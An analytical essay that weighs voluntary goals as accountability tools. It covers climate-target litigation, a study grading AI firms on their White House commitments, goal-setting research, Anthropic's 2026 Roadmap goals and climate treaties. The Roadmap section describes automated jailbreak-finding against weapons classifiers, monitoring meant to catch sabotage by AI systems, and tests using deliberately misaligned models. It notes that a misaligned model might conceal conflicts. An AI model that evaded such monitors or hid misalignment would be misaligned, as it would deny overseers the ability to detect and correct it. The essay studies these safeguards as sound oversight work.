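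TotalEnergies had to pay €8,000 to each of three campaign groups and €15,000 in legal costs, and to publish the judgment on its website for 180 days. It faced penalties of up to €20,000 a day if it did not comply, according to Insurance Journal's *French Court Penalizes TotalEnergies for Deceptive Greenwashing Claims* (2025). Jones Day's *Paris Judicial Court Dismisses Most of NGOs' Claims Against TotalEnergies* (2025) describes a narrower ruling, in which the court found only three of 44 communications misleading and ordered the removal of a single statement.

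New York's attorney general sued the American arm of the meat company JBS, alleging that it had "no viable plan" to reach net zero by 2040. A court dismissed the suit but allowed the attorney general to file it again, and the two sides settled. ESG Dive reports that JBS will put $1.1 million into a farming programme and send the attorney general yearly reviews of its public statements for three years. The settlement also requires JBS to call its target a "goal" instead of a "commitment" or "pledge", the kind of softer wording that had not protected TotalEnergies in Paris.

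On 17 February 2026, Australia's Federal Court dismissed a shareholder group's claim that the gas company Santos had no credible plan behind its emissions targets for 2030 and 2040. The legal magazine LSJ describes it as the first fully contested case in the world over a company's emissions targets. The court asked whether Santos had reasonable grounds for its targets. It gave weight to the process Santos had used to set them and to its warnings about uncertain technology, markets and regulation. The shareholder group had to pay the costs, according to The Nightly's *Oil and Gas*.

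Legal risk has made companies more careful about what they announce. Trellis' *It's time we all come to grips with today's emissions-reduction reality* reports that advisers once encouraged companies to set over-ambitious targets even if they had no clear way to reach them. One sustainability executive remembers in-house lawyers quickly approving a net zero pledge about five years ago, which would be unthinkable now. This caution may prevent empty promises but also discourage companies from publishing the honest stretch goals Karnofsky wants.

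### The 2023 White House commitments

AI companies have made public promises that outsiders can check. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models could do, but nobody was responsible for monitoring whether they did.

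In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators using the original wording. On weight security, for example, they asked whether a company kept the weights in a secure environment, had a programme to detect insider threats, and gave access only to staff who needed it. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

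The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The average for weight security was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The paper elsewhere gives this average as 23%, apparently because the software company Palantir has full marks in the detailed table but none in the text.

A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, so these figures do not show that the companies kept about half their promises. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A company with excellent but secret defences would have scored zero on weight security, and it might have good reason for secrecy because a detailed description could help thieves.

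The scores could also overstate what companies had done. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, largely because companies that made no such models received full marks. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. Wang and colleagues gave credit for such steps because the commitment did not define what a company had to do to "protect children", which also meant that no score could establish whether a company had done it.

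The scores are better evidence about accountability than about safety. More than a year after most of the companies promised to protect their model weights, the public could not tell whether most companies had done so. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, a forum without this information cannot judge the companies, even if they all kept their promises. The study did not examine whether low scorers lost customers, investors or staff, so it cannot show what consequences a poor record has.

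### How AI developers differ from the climate companies

Like the climate companies, AI developers set and mostly grade their own goals, but some of their goals are harder for outsiders to check. The climate researchers could use a company's reported emissions to work out whether it would have met a target it had abandoned. If a developer promises to match the jailbreak-finding skill of a whole bounty programme, outsiders can't tell whether it has succeeded, because only the developer has the results.

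But AI developers get far more attention. One person can read all 12 published safety frameworks, while nobody routinely follows the targets of 1,041 companies in every industry. A year after the White House commitments, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six answered. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause made headlines and set off a long public argument. A promise of that size is unlikely to disappear unnoticed, as Finnair's target did.

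Pressure from staff, which Karnofsky relies on, may also matter more. The climate study did not measure it, so its results neither support nor undermine his view.

Attention alone does not penalize a company, though. Anthropic's critics reacted to the loss of its most important promise, but very few of them may care about a missed deadline for an internal security project. Investors still bought the company's shares, which have not traded long enough to show whether missing a safety goal would affect the price.

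Anthropic's policy requires it to report missed goals. If it does, journalists will have something to write about, as they did after the admissions by FedEx and Kraft Heinz. A rival that publishes no dated goals avoids that risk. Reputational pressure is therefore greatest on the developers that disclose the most, which gives the others a reason not to follow them unless reporting is compulsory for all.

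## Whether stretch goals get the work done

Karnofsky's case rests partly on outsiders noticing when a company misses a goal. He also thinks a public goal changes what people inside the company work on. Psychologists and management researchers have tested similar claims since the 1960s, mostly on individuals and small groups. Anthropic's Roadmap now adds nine months of evidence from a frontier developer.

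### Experiments on difficult goals

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists who developed goal-setting theory, reviewed 35 years of research in *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002). They concluded that people with a specific, difficult goal outperform people who only try to do their best. In meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, the difference ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. At a difference of 0.6, the average person with such a goal does better than about 73% of the people without one.

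*The "Practical Significance" of Locke's Theory of Goal Setting* (Latham and Baldes, 1975) describes a field study of something close to a non-binding goal. Drivers at an American logging company were filling their trucks to about 60% of the legal weight. Managers gave them a goal of 94%, offered no money for reaching it, and promised not to retaliate if loads rose and then fell again. Loads rose to about 90%. Without the increase, the company would have had to spend a quarter of a million dollars on extra trucks to carry as much timber.

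The drivers already knew how to load a truck, and they could tell from the weight of each load how close they had come to the goal. Locke and Latham stress that goals work best when people have the ability, get feedback and are committed to the goal. The effect is smaller for complex work, which includes most AI safety work. In *Task Complexity as a Moderator of Goal Effects* (1987), Wood, Mento and Locke pooled 125 studies and found an effect of 0.76 standard deviations for easy tasks, such as tests of reaction time, but 0.42 for complex ones, such as scientific and engineering work.

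When people do not yet know how to do a task, Locke and Latham recommend a learning goal, such as finding several ways to approach it, because a performance target can distract them from working out a method. Some of Anthropic's goals are learning goals. Its "moonshot" projects were supposed to find out what extreme security would require, not to achieve it.

Two further meta-analyses are relevant to public goals that several departments share. *Unique Effects of Setting Goals on Behavior Change* (Epton, Currie and Armitage, 2017) combined 384 results from 141 papers and found a smaller average effect of 0.34. Goals worked particularly well when they were difficult, public and set for a group. *The Effect of Goal Setting on Group Performance* (Kleingeld, van Mierlo and Arends, 2011) found that specific, difficult group goals raised performance by 0.80 standard deviations compared with vague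 ones. But when members had individual goals that rewarded only their own performance, the group did much worse. If a company publishes a shared safety goal but still promotes each manager for shipping products, managers may put shipping ahead of safety.

### Goals that look impossible

Management researchers usually reserve "stretch goal" for something more extreme than a difficult goal. Sim Sitkin, Kelly See and colleagues (2011), in *The Paradox of Stretch Goals*, define it as a goal that seems impossible with an organisation's current abilities. They argue that such a goal can help an organisation that has recently done well and has resources to spare, because it can experiment and recover from failure. A struggling organisation is more likely to panic, or to risk its remaining resources on something unlikely to work. Yet struggling organisations are often the most attracted to stretch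 goals, because they are desperate enough to try something drastic, while successful ones tend to be content with what they are doing.

The paper makes a theoretical argument based on earlier research and does not test it. For *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*, Michael Shayne Gary, Miles Yang and colleagues (2017) ran two experiments in which participants managed a simulated company with either a moderate goal or a stretch goal. A few people with stretch goals did exceptionally well, but many others switched to a lower goal or concentrated on avoiding bankruptcy. Stretch goals did not improve average performance. They made results more uneven and people more willing to take risks, and they weakened commitment to the goal.

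One person running a simulated business for a few hours is a poor model of a company with thousands of employees. Still, the participants who gave up resemble the Anthropic staff who, in Karnofsky's account, lost their sense of urgency when the next security level required protection against states. The uneven results are also a bigger problem in safety than in business, because an investor can accept many failures for one large success, but one developer's excellent security does not make up for the theft of another's model weights.

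Anthropic describes its Roadmap goals as "ambitious, yet achievable", so most of them are closer to Locke and Latham's difficult goals than to Sitkin's impossible ones. The research supports that choice much more strongly than it supports the hope that a company will make great progress towards a goal it thinks it cannot reach.

### When people grade themselves

Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma (2004) tested a different danger in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*. They had people make words from sets of letters, mark their own answers and report how many words they had found. They told some people to do their best and gave others a target, with or without a cash reward. People who missed a target were more likely to overstate their results than people told to do their best, even when no money was at stake. They were most likely to do so when they had only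 just missed.

Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues extended the warning in *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), arguing that managers prescribe goals too freely and that goals can narrow attention, encourage risk and corrupt reporting. In one of their examples, the retailer Sears told its car mechanics in the early 1990s to bring in $147 an hour, and the mechanics overcharged customers and made unnecessary repairs. In *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* (2009), Locke and Latham replied that the critics relied too much on anecdotes and neglected a far larger body of favourable evidence.

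A later experiment suggests that whether specific goals encourage dishonesty depends on the person. In *Susceptibility to the "Dark Side" of Goal-Setting* (2016), Niven and Healy gave working adults either specific or vague goals for a negotiation in which they could lie and a word puzzle in which they could exaggerate their score. Specific goals increased dishonesty only among people who were already inclined to find moral excuses for bad behaviour.

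None of these people had to publish their results under their own names, in front of colleagues who knew what they had done. A company that grades itself in public risks more by exaggerating, but it also has more to gain, and it can describe a near miss with a word such as "achieved" without lying.

### Anthropic's eight goals

The table follows the eight Roadmap goals that Anthropic set in February 2026. All the grades are the company's own.

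| Goal in February 2026 | Original date | Changes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot" security research projects | 1 April 2026 | After the launch, Anthropic set goals for two projects and later moved the first phase of one from 15 May to 30 September | Launched; both projects "broadly achieved", one without the planned physical security controls |
| Improve security throughout the company ("leveling up across the board") | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added in October | Open |
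| Find jailbreaks internally as well as the whole bounty programme does | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Completed on 29 March; follow-up goal declined |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | In July, a later start for the 90-day limit on publishing a new version | Retired on 19 October; some work less extensive than intended |
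| Record and monitor all critical AI development ("eyes on everything") | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Publish a policy roadmap | 1 July 2026 | None | Declared fulfilled on 8 July |

Anthropic has therefore declared four goals complete, retired one and left three open. It has not recorded any of the eight as missed.

### The two documents

The easiest goals to complete required only a document. For example, Anthropic finished an internal report three days early, according to *Previous goals*, its archive of closed goals. The report was about the difficulty of detecting misuse under "zero data retention", an arrangement offered to many customers in which Anthropic does not keep their data.

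Anthropic had promised to follow the report with another goal within six weeks or announce that it would not. On 5 May it announced that it would not, because it was starting a major project on data retention for certain future models and thought that other internal processes would provide enough pressure. The terms of the goal allowed this, but the decision also means that Anthropic did not think a public deadline would help with at least one important project.

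The policy goal called for "ambitious policy proposals" to manage the industry's risks around the world. Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June and declared the goal fulfilled a week after the deadline. The framework would require developers to test for four categories of risk, publish summaries of the results and issue a risk report at least every six months. It would leave American states free to pass their own laws unless Congress passed a strong federal one. The goal included no criteria for judging whether proposals were ambitious, so almost any serious policy paper could have fulfilled it.

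### Finding jailbreaks

The clearest success is the goal on finding jailbreaks. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the people who had attacked its biological-weapons classifiers for bounties between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The comparison covered eight questions that the classifiers were meant to block, each tested on three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 contests and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

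Taking the best human submission each time is a fair and arguably demanding way to represent what hundreds of people could do together. But the 24 contests are weaker evidence than 24 independent tests would be, because the same eight questions appeared three times. The original goal covered classifiers for both chemical and biological weapons, while only biological weapons appear in the published comparison. Anthropic ran the contest and judged the winner, and promised a more detailed account.

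The system probably also benefited from general progress in AI during 2026, since better models are better at searching for weaknesses, but attackers can use better models too. The result measures how well Anthropic can find holes in its filters. Measuring how quickly the company closes them would take another test. Anthropic removed the goal from the Roadmap without setting a new one for this work, although it had originally hoped to keep improving and stay ahead of state-backed attackers.

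### The security projects

For its moonshot goal, Anthropic promised to choose one to three projects by 1 April, each of which should resolve its main open questions within six months. It chose two. The first would explore what the company's main workflows and computer systems would look like under extreme security, including networks cut off from the internet, and how much this would reduce productivity. The second would develop a way to "sign" a model's outputs so that anyone checking could trace them to a particular set of weights. This would help expose an attacker who had secretly altered or replaced a model.

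The first project's opening phase was to produce an inventory of the components the project would need and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Ten days before the interim deadline in May, Anthropic postponed this phase to the end of September, which was still within the six months it had originally allowed. It also said that isolated networks no longer looked feasible within the next year or two, when powerful AI might arrive.

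In October, Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. It had made the inventory and built prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity. It had also begun using some of the controls, which went beyond the opening phase, and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. However, it had prioritised other work over the physical security controls in the original description. The same day, Anthropic added the physical security of its data centres to the broader security goal, so part of the neglected work now has a new deadline of July 2027, nine months later.

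The signing project has a better record. Anthropic built a prototype that works on the systems serving its customers, and extended signing to all the model output that passes through its internal systems. This caught one rare and harmless error. The company also renamed the technique from "provable inference" to "inference verification", because it wants high assurance and thinks there are several ways to get it. The change may be sensible engineering, but it means readers can no longer hold the company to the word "provable". Anthropic says it "broadly achieved the second goal in full", which leaves unclear whether anything is missing.

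### The goal on Claude's Constitution

Under the alignment goal, Anthropic would keep the public version of Claude's Constitution up to date, check a sample of its training data for serious conflicts with the constitution, and assess whether its models behaved in line with it. The assessments would draw on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Researchers would also test their own arguments, probably by building deliberately misaligned models and seeing whether the assessments detected them.

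Anthropic loosened one part of the goal before the deadline. In February it had promised to publish a new version of the Constitution within 90 days of changing the one it used internally. In July it changed this to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new version. Anthropic called this a clarification, but training a model takes time, so the public may have to wait longer for the text.

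Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form" on 19 October, after the 1 October deadline had passed, but much of the work had gone ahead. The company had kept the Constitution public and up to date. Interpretability had become an important part of its assessments, although it had expressed less confidence in this part of the goal. It had also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but "not as extensively" as it had intended.

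The check on training data had found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A recent repeat also found nothing. Dropping a redundant check is reasonable, but this one was designed to catch only conflicts that Claude itself could detect, so it could not rule out subtler conflicts or ones that a misaligned model withheld.

Anthropic gave no comparable reason for doing less testing of its alignment arguments. In February it had written that it needed more exercises before it could call this testing thorough. By its own description, it probably missed this part of the goal. A plain grade would have been "partly achieved", with a new date for the rest. Instead, Anthropic said it would reflect on which alignment goals work best and publish more about its thinking. It kept only the 90-day promise about the Constitution.

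Since October, alignment has therefore had no dated goal, although it is one of the Roadmap's four subjects and a main concern about advanced AI. The RSP that Anthropic listed as current in December still includes alignment assessments in its plan for automated research, and the Roadmap's closing section lists alignment audits among the things the company expects to have in place by then. The company evidently intends to continue the assessments, but no public goal now specifies how extensive they should be or when they should be done.

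### Whether the goals caused the work

A completed goal may describe work that Anthropic would have done anyway. Some of the timing suggests that the deadlines mattered. Anthropic finished the data-retention report three days before it was due, and dated the completion of both moonshot projects to the day of their deadline. People often finish just before a deadline because they are working to it, but the timing could look the same if Anthropic had based the deadlines on an existing schedule.

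The postponement in May shows that a single deadline does little to bind a company. Anthropic moved staff from one security goal to another because it expected greater safety benefits, and it may well have been right. The Roadmap affected what Anthropic had to explain to readers, but it did not protect the project's resources. Anthropic has both of the advantages that Sitkin and his colleagues say make ambitious goals safer to pursue, recent success and plenty of money, but it evidently did not have enough suitable people to do both jobs at once.

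In October 2024, Anthropic published what it called "non-binding descriptions" of the safeguards it intended to build for ASL-3, including access controls, real-time classifiers, after-the-fact monitoring of conversations and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Seven months later, it activated ASL-3 protections that included classifiers and access controls. The plans were as flexible as a Roadmap goal, but unlike most Roadmap goals, they were meant to meet a firm requirement in the old RSP.

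Mowshowitz, a critic of the new policy, finds no hard commitments in it, but he still thinks the Roadmap will influence what Anthropic chooses to do.

The best evidence about cause would come from goals that need many departments to cooperate, because Anthropic gives this as its main reason for having public goals. So far, the completed goals have mostly produced documents, prototypes and a research tool. The three that remain open would change how much of the company works:

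- "Leveling up across the board" means achieving "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. Anthropic will decide which items count as done and how many make a strong majority.
- The automated investigations should detect coordinated misuse across many users, with little or no human involvement. They will begin with possible cyberattacks on some of Anthropic's products.
- "Eyes on everything" requires the central logs and AI searches that appear in Anthropic's plan for automated research.

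Anthropic described the last two goals in the same words in May as in October, so it has not made them easier. It had not reported progress on either by the October update.

### The promise not to weaken a goal

Anthropic promised to "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious simply because it could not carry them out. Broadening the security effort to cover data centres and the platforms on which Anthropic's software runs does not break this promise, because it clearly made the goal harder. Declining a follow-up goal on data retention does not break it either, because Anthropic had given itself that option.

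The delay to the first moonshot project also seems consistent with it. Anthropic announced the new date before the old one had passed, left the content of the phase unchanged, and explained which work would come first. The missing physical controls are harder to judge, because Anthropic says it chose other work and outsiders can't tell whether it could have done both.

This exposes a weakness in the promise. An organisation that cannot finish everything has to set priorities, and it can then truthfully describe each unfinished task as a lower priority. In the example of the stolen weights, suppose the company has 10 security engineers but would need 30 to build its state-proof vault, so the engineers work on other defences instead. The company could truthfully say either that it was unable to build the vault or that it decided other defences were more urgent, but only the first explanation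 would count against the promise.

The Constitution goal comes closest to a breach. Anthropic retired it after the deadline, admitted that some of the work had fallen short, and did not explain the shortfall. It said it retired the goal because it wanted to think about which goals are most effective. That reason would have been more convincing if Anthropic had given it before the deadline or announced a replacement goal with it. This does not prove that Anthropic dropped the goal because it could not meet it.

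The record is also evidence against the most cynical view of self-grading, because outsiders can find the missing physical controls and the reduced alignment testing only because Anthropic disclosed them. The companies whose climate targets disappeared did nothing comparable. If Schweitzer's experiment is a guide, the risk lies in how a company grades its near misses. Anthropic was more generous to itself there, using "broadly achieved" and "retired" where a stricter examiner might have written "partly missed".

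Anthropic will have another opportunity to explain what happened to the alignment work in its next Risk Report, which is due by February 2027.

### What an outside examiner can add

Outsiders have begun to check other parts of Anthropic's account. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed their early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact confidential material, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether they mattered to its findings.

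The review shows that an outsider with good access can accept a company's main conclusion and still disagree about an important detail. An outsider could also inspect the comparison of jailbreaks, or ask how much alignment testing Anthropic had originally planned. The RSP does not require such an outside examination of the Roadmap. However, METR is now one of the company's embedded evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It said that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything that bears on its safety decisions, which is also a reason to have outsiders check its grades.

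### A deadline that came early

Most of the Roadmap goals have a common deadline in addition to their individual dates. Anthropic thought it plausible that AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027", and expected to accomplish most of the goals by then. These included the moonshot projects, internal jailbreak-finding, automated investigations, the policy roadmap, "eyes on everything" and consistent alignment audits.

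That point may have arrived sooner. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a 10 November 2026 filing for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company said it had determined that it had met its automated-research threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, the company had concluded, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

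By 10 November, Anthropic had declared the moonshot projects, the jailbreak-finding and the policy roadmap complete. It was carrying out alignment assessments but had retired the goal that governed them. The automated investigations and "eyes on everything" remained open. Anthropic could reasonably say that it had accomplished most of the list, especially since the threshold was based on a forecast. But "eyes on everything" is meant to detect sabotage by insiders and by AI systems, and it is most valuable when AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic could therefore finish it on schedule and still be too late to address that danger.

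### The next dates

In October, Anthropic added two policy goals. By 15 December 2026 it is due to publish a proposal on how governments can support embedded evaluators, including who should pay for them, what access they need and how to protect their independence. By 15 January 2027 it is due to either publish a framework for controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to, so the second goal will be hard to fail.

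Amodei's November essay already covers some of this material, outlining five principles for legislation that include embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors. Anthropic could develop the essay into either document, but the latest entries in the Roadmap's log date from 19 October, and none lists the essay as progress towards the goals. In early December, the first proposal was still outstanding and due within days.

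The automated investigations and "eyes on everything" are due on 1 January 2027. Unlike the policy papers, they require working systems, and "eyes on everything" also requires teams across the company to let others record their work and search the records.

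## What climate agreements show about goals and minimums

Supporters of stretch goals hope that a goal will raise the minimum requirement over time, because people working towards something better gradually stop accepting less, while critics think a goal reduces the pressure to raise it. Anthropic's Roadmap can't show who is right, because it is less than a year old and no rule ties the company's minimums to it. Governments, however, have combined minimums and goals in climate and energy agreements since the 1990s.

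### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 relied on binding minimums. Most industrialised countries accepted legal limits on their emissions for 2008 to 2012 that together came to about 5% below 1990 levels. A country that exceeded its limit would have to make up the excess plus 30% in the next period, and could not sell emissions credits in the meantime.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they rose well above that level instead. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw, saying that staying in would mean sending about C$14 billion abroad. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the commitment period ended, so Canada never formally missed its target or faced the penalty for missing it.

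The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets, some by buying credits and some, like Russia, with little effort. Their record looks better because Canada left, just as companies' climate records look better if nobody counts the targets they dropped. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Japan and Russia refused new targets after 2012. Anthropic had promised to pause, and it similarly withdrew that promise before it had to keep it.

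### How the Paris Agreement divides its promises

Governments took the opposite approach in the 2015 Paris Agreement. Almost every country joined, and none has to reach a particular level of emissions.

| Part of the agreement | What governments agreed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | To hold warming "well below" 2°C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C | A collective goal, with no share for each country |
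| Submitting pledges | Each country "shall" submit a new pledge every five years | Binding |
| Ambition of pledges | Each new pledge "will" go beyond the last and reflect the country's highest possible ambition | Disputed until 2025 |
| Achieving pledges | Each country "shall" pursue measures at home with the aim of achieving its pledge | Binding to try, but not to succeed |

The negotiators chose these verbs carefully. On the last day in Paris, American officials noticed that the text said rich countries "shall" adopt emissions targets for their whole economies, instead of the "should" they had expected. Adding this binding minimum might have obliged President Obama to seek the Senate's approval, which he was unlikely to get, and the agreement could have lost its second-largest emitter. The French hosts treated the word as a drafting error and corrected it.

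The Paris Agreement's weak obligations may have made it easier for the United States to join and rejoin, but the country still left in 2020 and again in January 2026.

### The five-year ratchet

The Paris Agreement has a ratchet mechanism meant to make up for weak first pledges. Governments submit their pledges, officially called nationally determined contributions, every five years, as Global Issues' *New climate pledges do little to correct global warming projection, UN warns* (2025) explains. Two years before each round, they compare their combined progress with the temperature goal in a "global stocktake". Each country then writes a new pledge, which should go further than its last. Between rounds, countries report on their progress every two years, and outside experts review the reports.

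This ratchet applies to the pledges, which governments do not have to achieve. The binding duties have hardly changed since 2015. In effect, the ratchet moves a near-term goal towards a long-term one, but creates no minimum level of emissions cuts that it could then raise. The compliance committee cannot force a country to do more, because the agreement requires it to be "non-punitive".

A pledge can also become stricter without requiring extra effort. Suppose a country has pledged to emit no more than 100 million tonnes in 2030, but its existing policies will cut emissions to 80 million. If it now pledges 90 million for 2035, the new pledge is stricter than the old one, but the country could still let its emissions rise. Some of the new pledges were weaker than existing policies, according to Business Today (2025).

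Many governments were late to meet the agreement's clearest minimum, which requires them only to write down a plan. Health Policy Watch reports that only 60 of the 193 parties had submitted or announced targets for 2035 by 30 September 2025, even though the UN had already extended the deadline from February. A year later, about a third of countries had still not submitted one.

### Indonesia's conditional pledge

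Many developing countries have made two-part pledges. They promise the unconditional part whatever happens and the larger, conditional part only if they receive enough foreign money and technology. The unconditional part serves as a minimum, although the agreement does not oblige a country to achieve it. The conditional part resembles an if-then commitment, but other countries' help triggers it rather than a dangerous capability.

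Indonesia first pledged to cut its 2030 emissions by 29% on its own or 41% with help. In 2022 it raised these figures to 31.89% and 43.20%, according to Enerdata's *Indonesia's updated NDC aims to achieve peak in GHG emissions by 2030*. The target without help rose slightly more, as one would expect if the goal were raising the minimum.

But Indonesia measured these cuts against a forecast of its 2030 emissions under "business as usual", about 2.87 billion tonnes. The unconditional pledge therefore allowed about 1.95 billion tonnes and the conditional one about 1.63 billion. Argus Media puts Indonesia's 2019 emissions at 1.145 billion tonnes. On these figures, Indonesia could receive all the help it asked for, meet its more ambitious pledge and still emit roughly 40% more than in 2019.

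Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, found that the forecast was well above the emissions Indonesia's actual policies would produce. Almost 60% of the promised cuts would come from forestry. Outside forestry, Indonesia would probably meet both targets without further effort while almost doubling its emissions. Expressing the targets as percentages had made both the minimum and the goal look more demanding than they were.

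Indonesia dropped this two-part format in its next pledge, submitted on 27 October 2025. The pledge instead gives absolute emissions for 2035 of 1.26 billion and 1.49 billion tonnes, about 10% and 30% above 2019 levels. WRI's *Indonesia Submits Its National Climate Commitment With New Emissions Targets* (2025) welcomed the change to absolute amounts as more transparent. Excluding forestry and other land use, the increases are 54% and 84%, according to Climate Action Tracker.

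Indonesia still has two figures, but they now depend on how fast the economy grows. *IESR* (2025), a news report on an Indonesian energy institute's response, describes both scenarios as conditional. If so, Indonesia no longer has an unconditional figure for 2035, which leaves it with goals but no minimum. The new format makes this easier to see, because anyone can compare a number of tonnes with 2019 emissions.

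### How expected warming has changed

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates each year how much the world will warm by 2100 if governments keep their pledges, and how much if they only continue their current policies. In 2015 it expected 3 to 3.5°C if governments met their first pledges. Scoop's *UN emissions report* gives the 2019 estimate as 3.2°C. The estimate fell to 2.6 to 2.8°C by 2024 and to 2.3 to 2.5°C in 2025 (NewClimate Institute, 2025). The lower end of the 2025 range assumed that countries would also meet their conditional pledges, so meeting those would reduce warming by about 0.2°C.

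In October 2026, the estimate of warming if governments keep their promises rose to 2.6°C, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action*. Current policies would lead to 2.8°C, the same as a year earlier and down from 3.1°C in 2024. The gap between promises and policies had shrunk only because the promises had become weaker. The American withdrawal accounts for some of this, and UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) had expected it to add about 0.1°C.

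Each of these UNEP figures is the level of warming that the world has a 66% chance of staying below, not a best guess, as Jendrischik (2026) explains in *Emissions Gap Report 2026*. Under current policies, warming has about a one-in-three chance of exceeding 2.8°C and a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 3.4°C.

Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) estimates warming of 2.7°C under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. If they also meet their binding long-term targets, many of them for around 2050, the estimate falls to 2.1°C. Governments promise much more for the distant future than for the next decade, when today's politicians might have to answer for the results. The researchers conclude that collective action has stalled for five years. The ratchet produced a new round of pledges during that period, but they did not noticeably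 improve the outlook.

### Moving the benchmark

UNEP also had to change how it measures the shortfall. Until 2025 it compared pledges with scenarios in which warming never exceeded 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C. Those scenarios assumed that emissions would start falling around 2020, but they did not. The new benchmark allows warming to peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100.

This makes the shortfall look smaller. If countries achieve all their pledges, including the conditional ones, their emissions in 2035 will be 16 billion tonnes above the new benchmark and 25 billion above the old one. UNEP published both figures in its summary, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces, so readers can see how much of the apparent improvement comes from the change of benchmark. An AI developer that replaced an unreachable goal could likewise publish its performance against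 both the old goal and the new one.

Because governments lost several years, the new path requires emissions to fall by 5.7% a year until 2035, compared with 5.0% under the old benchmark. Inger Andersen, who heads UNEP, insists in Fortune (2026) that the "1.5 target is still the goal", though the world must now reach it by bringing temperatures back down. A goal can evidently stay in place after it has been missed. This helps if it keeps governments working, but it also means there is no definite date on which anyone has to account for missing the goal.

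### How much credit the agreement deserves

UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering warming projections, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Bill Hare, who runs the think tank Climate Analytics, says in e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* that the agreement "helped steer countries' policies and public expectations". According to the same article, scientists thought in 2015 that warming could reach 5°C. That was an extreme case, so measuring progress from it overstates the agreement's effect.

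A third of the 0.3°C fall in projected warming between the 2024 and 2025 reports came only from changes in how it was calculated, according to Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming*.

Cheaper technology explains another part. Since 2015, solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts. Germany began subsidising solar panels, and China began mass-producing them, years before the agreement. The agreement may have increased demand for panels later, but governments that buy them because they are the cheapest source of electricity would do so without it.

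The timing is also ambiguous. Global emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). This fits the view that Paris slowed their growth, but carbon dioxide emissions from energy had already levelled off in 2014, and the later period includes the pandemic. UNEP does find evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. It is harder to establish whether governments would have adopted the same policies without the agreement, because nearly every country joined at once, leaving no comparison group.

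The evidence is consistent with an ambitious collective goal and regular reporting raising national efforts modestly. It does not support the hope that they will raise those efforts enough. UNEP calculates that emissions must fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to meet the new benchmark, but current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15%.

### A goal that gained legal weight

In March 2023, at Vanuatu's urging, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. In a unanimous advisory opinion on 23 July 2025, the court rejected some governments' argument that the Paris Agreement left the content of each pledge to the country making it.

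The judges treated 1.5°C as the parties' primary temperature goal, even though the treaty mentions it only as something to pursue. They relied partly on later summits, including Glasgow in 2021 and Dubai in 2023, where governments endorsed the figure again. They then used the goal to interpret the duty to submit pledges. A government has some discretion over its pledge, but it must do its utmost to make the pledge reflect its highest possible ambition. Together, the pledges must also be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. How ambitious a country's pledge must be depends on its responsibility for past emissions and its means.

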